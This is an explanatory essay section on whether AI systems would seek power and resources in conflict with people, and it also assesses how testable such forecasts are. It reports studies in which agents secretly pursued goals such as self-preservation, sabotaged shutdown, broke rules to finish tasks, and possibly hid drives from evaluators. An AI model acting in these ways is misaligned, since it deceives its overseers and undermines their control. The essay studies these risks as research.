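Some agents pursue power because someone tells them to. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested five older models in 400 office scenarios, each with a short, harmless task that an agent could complete honestly. The researchers sometimes gave the agent a long-term goal, such as preserving itself or gaining influence, and checked whether it pursued that goal secretly. Adding a goal increased scheming more than anything else they varied. Some agents schemed even without a goal, a hint or any pressure. However, the scheming rates are a poor guide to ordinary work, because the researchers kept only scenarios in which at least one model had schemed when given both a goal and a hint.

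Present AI systems show that an agent can be dangerous without its own drive to acquire resources. An owner who wants more money or influence can supply the goal, and the agent may then pursue it by means the owner never sees.

Training that rewards success might also make models more willing to use such means. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 stages of its later training. They used the 76 questions of InstrumentalEval, a test from *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (Yufei He and colleagues, 2025). Another model judged whether each answer expressed ideas such as evading shutdown or running copies of itself.

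Before the model was trained by reward on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, 19 of its 76 answers did so. The number rose to 35 early in that training and fell to 9 by the end, so more training by reward did not steadily increase such answers, at least in this model. But a second judge disagreed with the first on almost a third of the answers, and on nearly half at the peak. The test also covers only what a model writes, and none of its six categories is about gathering resources.

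### Experiments that could separate the explanations

To test whether an agent has a stable drive to acquire resources, researchers could offer it spare credits, storage or computing time in dozens of unrelated tasks that don't need them. They could also leave it running after it finishes a task. If the agent kept accumulating resources in most of these situations, its tasks would not easily explain the behavior.

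Whether a model is imitating stories from its training text is harder to test. Researchers could describe the two starving agents as two accounts in a spreadsheet, with the same options and consequences. If GPT-4o stopped taking the other agent's energy, the story probably influenced it more than the resource did. A more direct test would compare two models trained on the same text, except that one had seen no stories about machines seizing power. This would be expensive, and filtering would miss some stories.

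Researchers would also have to rule out the possibility that a model misunderstood its instructions. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues mention earlier studies in which models often sabotaged attempts to shut them down, and a later analysis that attributed much of the sabotage to ambiguous instructions.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Instrumental Choices*, only 11 of the 1,680 transcripts clearly showed that the agent suspected a test, and it took the shortcut in one of those 11. Agents may have suspected a test in other transcripts without writing it down. Studying the patterns of activity inside a model could help, particularly if researchers found a pattern that was active whenever the model gathered resources and could switch it off.

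### Small tests and far more capable systems

Moving 500 credits is much less serious than taking the land people live on, and Thorstad argues that a system that pursues some resources will not necessarily pursue them to the point of catastrophe. He also expects mistakes like the key-collecting agent's to become rarer as systems learn from a wider range of situations. Wang and colleagues' results offer some support for this. On 63 of their reconstructed incidents, the newer model Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12 per cent of runs, compared with 15 to 35 per cent for the five other models.

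But better planning will not always lead to restraint. A more patient model would probably preserve the energy reserve, but it might also build a private supply and stop depending on its neighbours. A more capable agent would get stuck less often on today's tasks, but people would give it harder ones, and it would have more ways to break the rules to finish them.

Good behaviour in a test is also weaker evidence when the system can tell what the test is for. A system with a drive for power would have reason to hide it while people could still switch it off. Careful training would produce a clean record like GPT-5.5's, and nothing in the results suggests concealment, but a sufficiently capable system could produce the same record by hiding such a drive.

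Even a low rate of violations could matter if enough agents are running. In *Instrumental Choices*, agents broke the rules in 1.9 per cent of tasks when the official route was open. At that rate, a million such tasks a day would produce 19,000 violations. Most would be as minor as a transfer of credits, and people could reverse many of them. A single violation by a far more capable agent might be too large to reverse.

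## How far such forecasts can be tested

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody has observed one competing with people for land and energy. But Moravec and de Garis predicted dates for some of the steps that would lead there, and several of those dates have passed.

### Moravec's robot generations

In 1993 Moravec predicted four generations of general-purpose robots, each with roughly the abilities of a class of animal. He gave the computing power each would need in MIPS (millions of instructions per second). His article *Rise of the Robots* (1999) raised all the figures, and Scientific American's 2008 update of it raised the lowest one again.

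| Robot's abilities | Expected in (1993) | MIPS needed (1993) | MIPS needed (1999) | MIPS needed (2008) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reptile | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Mammal | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Primate | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Human | 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

The hardware arrived earlier than Moravec predicted. An ordinary desktop computer managed more than 10,000 MIPS in 2008, ten times what he had originally thought a reptile-class robot would need. Jetson Thor, a computer for robots that Nvidia began selling in 2025, is rated at about 2,000 trillion low-precision operations a second, 20 times the highest figure in the table. A low-precision multiplication does less than most of the instructions Moravec had in mind, but even if ten of them count as one instruction, Jetson Thor is fast enough for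 his human-class robot.

Moravec expected the reptile stage by 2010, with machines as big as people that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. In 2008 he counted only about 10,000 commercial mobile robots at work in the world, most of which followed wires under the floor. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot, which human operators would steer remotely through chores it had not learned. Driverless taxis and warehouse robots work well, but each does one kind of job. The reptile stage is therefore at least 15 years late.

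Machine reasoning has advanced faster than Moravec predicted. He expected robots to reason and to understand language in general only in the 2030s, after they had learned to move, adapt and imagine the physical world. But language models learned to hold conversations without bodies, and AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Moravec's observation that reasoning is easier for machines than seeing and moving, now called Moravec's paradox, has held up much better than his timetable.

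The order in which machines take over different kinds of work affects the conflict. Moravec thought robots would take over farming and manufacturing while people lived by selling each other services. Instead, AI has moved first into programming and office work, and people still build and repair the power stations. In Mohseni's terms, machines have gained capability faster than independence from people, so people keep some bargaining power as long as robots lag behind.

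Moravec also wrote that his main assumption, that enough computing power will eventually bring human-level ability, could prove wrong if people found skills that robots still lacked even with enough power to match a whole brain. By his own figures, reliably tidying an unfamiliar kitchen may now be such a skill. But he set no deadline for programmers to catch up with the hardware, and a defender of the assumption can always raise the estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain. Moravec raised his own estimate from 10 million MIPS in 1993 to 100 million in 1999 without changing the date he predicted for human-class robots.

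### De Garis's atomic memory

In 2008 de Garis extended Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two, and concluded that computers would store one bit on each atom by about 2020. IBM researchers stored a bit on a single atom in 2017, but only near absolute zero and with a laboratory microscope. Commercial flash memory still uses tens of millions of atoms per bit. The largest solid-state drives announced in 2025 hold about 2 × 10^15 bits, while de Garis expected 10^24 in a hand-held object. Closing the gap would take 29 more doublings, which at one every two years would last until the 2080s. That is still early enough to fit his forecast of a war.

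He was also wrong about how machines would become intelligent. He thought neuroscientists would first have to explain how brains produce intelligence, and engineers would then copy the circuits. Developers of language models have made much progress by training on text, without any such explanation.

These results are evidence about premise 1, that machines will far exceed human ability, but hardly any evidence about the others. An observation supports a forecast only if it was more likely under that forecast than under its rivals. Someone who expected gentle, easily satisfied robots in 2040 could have drawn the same hardware curve as Moravec, so the curve is not evidence for either view about conflict. A missed date is equally weak evidence against the prediction of conflict, because robots that arrive 20 years late could still outbid people for land.

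### What research on long-range forecasting has found

Moravec and de Garis were not unusually bad at predicting dates. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 published dates for human-level AI and found that they often differed by fifty years. About a third of the 62 predictions they classed as expert put human-level AI 16 to 25 years in the future, near enough to be exciting but too distant to be checked soon. They also tested the joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, and found that only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, too few to support it.

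Experts do best at tasks that they can repeat and that give them quick feedback on their mistakes, and predicting the first human-level AI offers neither. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress that comes from steady work and money, which they call "grind", from progress that depends on insight, which nobody can schedule. Forecasts based on Moore's law assume that only grind is needed, which was a fair assumption about chips but a poor one about household robots.

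The paper's best-known result, that experts and non-experts make the same predictions, was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces it to a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agree. The column recorded how each person had arrived at a date, and "expert authority" was one of the options. The misreading put Moravec and Good on both sides of the comparison and counted Warwick, a professor of cybernetics, as a non-expert.

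Armstrong sorted the predictors by occupation and found that researchers working on general AI put it 10 to 25 years away in 54 per cent of their predictions, compared with 27 per cent for other AI researchers, 47 per cent for futurists and 13 per cent for everyone else. People who already believe that general AI is close are more likely to choose it as a career, so the difference does not show that researchers working on general AI knew more.

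Luke Muehlhauser, whose timeline of early arguments appeared in the first section, later studied old forecasts of all kinds that looked at least ten years ahead. He reported in *How feasible is long range forecasting* (2019) that he could learn little from them, because many were too vague to score and few included probabilities. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published his study, also notes that people may stop measuring the quantity in question before the forecast comes due. Moravec's timetable has both problems, since there is no agreed definition of a reptile-class robot and engineers have mostly stopped measuring computing speed in MIPS.

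A few long-range forecasts are precise enough to score. In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and non-specialists how likely various countries were to openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked about changes to countries' borders. The last forecast period ended in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024) by squaring the difference between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent gives a score of 0.25.

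In forecasts about nuclear weapons, specialists had an average score of 0.034 and the others 0.057 (lower is better), and the specialists kept their lead over 25 years. In forecasts about borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that chance could easily explain. As forecasts reached further into the future, errors grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Expertise can therefore help over 25 years, but it does not always, and the forecasters could not easily have known in advance which subject it would help with.

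The study had only 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they answered quickly. The answer scale went up in steps of ten percentage points, so 65 per cent of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that forecasters had a reasonable chance of predicting. Countries had built nuclear weapons and lost territory before, and over 25 years 12 per cent of the nuclear questions and 23 per cent of the border questions ended in a change. Machines have never taken over humanity's resources, so forecasters have no past rate to start from.

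### Expert estimates of extinction

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions, to estimate risks to humanity. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. The figures were 20 and 9 per cent for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and 3 and 0.38 per cent for extinction caused by AI.

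*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. People who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look harder for evidence that suits them when any embarrassment from being wrong is far off. Another explanation is that the worried participants expect the danger to come late, so their short-run forecasts resemble everyone else's.

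By September 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal performance at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 per cent. Across that question and three others on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

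The experts' accuracy on some questions does not show that they are also right about extinction. They did worse than the superforecasters on green technology, where they expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that continued the existing trend. The Forecasting Research Institute found no meaningful correlation between a person's accuracy so far and their estimates of long-term risk.

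Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain part of the disagreement. Superforecasters in the tournament more than quadrupled their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, to at least 1.5 per cent, when asked to assume that transformative AI would arrive by 2070. They should therefore be more worried now than in 2022. Other skilled forecasters were already much more worried. Thirteen members of the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 per cent, assuming that no catastrophe happened before advanced AI arrived.

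In surveys, AI researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at a few per cent or more, but their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers. Some gave a median chance of 5 per cent that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Others, asked about the chance that this would happen because humans could not control AI, gave a median of 10 per cent, even though their question covered only some of the ways it could happen. The researchers also gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047 and that they could do every job by 2116. The gap of nearly seventy years suggests that the respondents had not thought the matter through.

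A smaller survey by Severin Field in 2025 suggests that many AI experts have not considered the arguments in this area closely. Only 21 per cent of his 111 respondents had heard of instrumental convergence. None of these surveys included a question specifically about conflict over resources, and people could be disempowered without any contest over land or energy.

Waiting until 2100 will not settle the matter either. If humanity has died out, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. If it survives, the forecaster who put the risk of extinction at 1 per cent will have given survival a 99 per cent chance, and the one who said 6 per cent will have given it 94 per cent. Someone who had trusted both equally should then trust the first only slightly more, by about 51 to 49.

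### The dispute over falsifiability

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), the company Mechanize objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on parables and analogies instead of evidence, and that its thesis is compatible with any behaviour by present AI systems. Mechanize, which Barnett helped to found, makes training environments for AI and wants to automate all work, so it has a strong interest in the book being wrong.

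A claim cannot be tested if its defenders can fit it to anything that happens. Suppose someone treats theft by a machine as proof that it has a drive for resources, and honesty as equally good proof that it is hiding that drive. No experiment on the machine could change this person's mind.

Other claims have not been tested yet. In 1705 Edmond Halley predicted that a comet would return in about 1758, but he died in 1742, before the prediction could be tested. Hanson's prediction about wages is in the same position. Armstrong and Sotala class it as a scenario, which states what will follow if certain conditions are met. Nobody can yet cheaply copy minds that do all human work, but if someone does, people will be able to check Hanson's prediction against ordinary wage statistics.

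The claim in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is easy to falsify in principle. It would be false if someone built a superintelligence and people were still living alongside it a century later. But if it is true, nobody will survive the test to record the result. That is a good reason not to run the test, though it isn't evidence for or against the claim.

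Mechanize's argument is stronger when it concerns present AI systems. In *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky himself wrote that if one result would raise a person's confidence in a theory, the opposite result must lower it, though not necessarily by the same amount. Suppose a dangerous machine would pass a test 90 per cent of the time, because it usually hides its intentions, and a safe one would pass 99 per cent of the time. Someone who starts out 50 per cent confident that a machine is dangerous should go up to 91 per cent if it fails, but only down to 48 per cent if it passes.

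So it can be reasonable to worry a lot about one bad result and take little comfort from a good one, but it is unreasonable to take none. If the machine passed 20 such tests, and the results were independent, the chance that it was dangerous would fall to 13 per cent. But a machine skilled at hiding its intentions would tend to pass all 20, so the true figure could be much higher.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the book that an outcome can be easy to predict even when the path to it is not. For example, an ice cube in hot water will melt, though nobody can predict where each molecule will go. In his essay *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology* (2024), Yudkowsky answers people who trust only past results. He imagines the promoter of a Ponzi scheme telling doubters to ignore theory and look at the evidence that every investor has been paid.

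Both examples show that a good theory can justify a prediction that nobody has tested directly. But physicists have tested thermodynamics repeatedly, and many Ponzi schemes have collapsed as accountants predicted. The theory that powerful machines will take everything has no comparable record. Mechanize's more hopeful view depends on the theory that machines which behave well today will still do so once they no longer need people, and that theory has no such record either.

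Some of Yudkowsky's predictions can be tested. In 2021 he and Christiano disagreed about how suddenly AI would improve, and chose the mathematical olympiad as a test. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 per cent chance that an AI would win gold by 2025, and Christiano settled on 8 per cent. An AI did win gold by then, which favours Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's by a factor of about two. The result is evidence about how fast AI improves, but hardly any evidence about how a superintelligence would use resources such as farmland.

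### Multiplying the premises

Since nobody can observe the outcome in advance, forecasters often divide the prediction into steps and estimate the probability of each one. A forecaster could add a sixth premise to the five given at the start, that neither humans nor other machines stop the machines that seek more resources. If each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.8^6, or about 26 per cent.

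The premises are probably not independent. If machines are much more capable than people, they are also harder to stop. If training gives them endless wants, it has probably also failed to make them care much about people. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and each premise is 95 per cent likely if it is hard and 65 per cent likely if it is easy. Each premise still has an 80 per cent chance overall, but the chance of all six rises to 41 per cent. With the strongest possible dependence, it would be 80 per cent.

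Dependence between premises can also lower the probability that all of them are true. For example, very capable machines could reach the asteroids sooner, which makes it less likely that taking human land is their best option. Six premises can each be 80 per cent likely and still have no chance of all being true, if at least one fails in every possible future. To get a reliable product, a forecaster has to estimate the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true.

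When people forecast an outcome that depends on several stages, they often forget to estimate the chance of each stage on the assumption that the earlier ones have been passed. In August 2015 the election analyst Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. At 50 per cent each, they gave him about a 2 per cent chance, but he won. A candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than he first seemed, so his chances in the later stages should have been set higher. Yudkowsky uses this example to warn against what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy.

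In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith estimated the probabilities of six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. He gave 65 per cent to the first, that powerful planning systems would be feasible by 2070, and 95 per cent to the last, that human disempowerment would be a catastrophe. He gave the lowest probability, 40 per cent, to the premises that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still looked attractive, and that power-seeking systems would go on to disempower nearly everyone. Multiplying the six estimates gave a probability of about 5 per cent that all the premises were true. A year later he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

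A single chain also leaves out other ways to reach a similar result. Moravec's market version also needs superior machines, but beyond that requires only that they use the same land and energy as people, that buying these is cheaper than building elsewhere, that most people own too little to keep up, and that governments do not make up the difference. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of holding and is independent of the others, and the two chains share only the first step, the chance that at least one chain holds is 48 per cent.

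If every step is given a 50 per cent chance, the combined probability is less than 5 per cent. Multiplying the steps is useful for finding out which one two people disagree about, but much less useful for producing a final number. Each added route also makes the prediction vaguer. The 48 per cent figure covers both the death of everyone and a future in which many people cannot afford rent, and these call for very different responses.

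### Nearer observations

Each form of the prediction implies some things that people could observe long before the end.

| Form of the prediction | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines outbid people | Food, rent and power take a growing share of ordinary incomes as AI firms expand, and those firms sell more and more to each other | Incomes keep up with land and energy prices, or most new computing goes to deserts and orbit |
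| Indifferent machines take what they need | More capable agents gather spare resources in unrelated tasks, with nothing in their instructions to explain it | Restraint holds as agents become more capable, even when they have no sign that anyone is watching |
| Machines and humans fight | Abilities jump suddenly, and agents break agreements as soon as it pays | Progress is gradual and measurable, and agents keep agreements at a loss to themselves |
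| Humans fight over the machines | Governments threaten to attack each other's data centres, or large organised groups support violence | Rival governments agree on limits and let each other inspect |

The market version is the easiest to test, because statistical agencies already publish most of the figures and the change would take years. The main difficulty is finding the cause of a price rise, since bad harvests and old power lines also raise prices. Researchers can compare places with and without data centres, as the studies of electricity bills did. If AI firms grew tenfold and poor households spent no more of their income on food and energy, Moravec's mechanism would look much weaker.

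Forecasts of a sudden takeover are the hardest to test. If one AI gained a decisive lead as quickly as Soares expects, prices and wages might look normal until shortly before the takeover, and the AI could have behaved well in every experiment. A decade without warning signs should therefore reduce fears of displacement through markets much more than fears of a sudden takeover.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find questions whose answers, due by 2030, would most change their minds. The worried group gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics 0.12 per cent. One of the best questions they found was whether an independent body such as METR would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected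 the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by about one point. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a major fall in population, the sceptics gave 30 per cent and the worried group 40.
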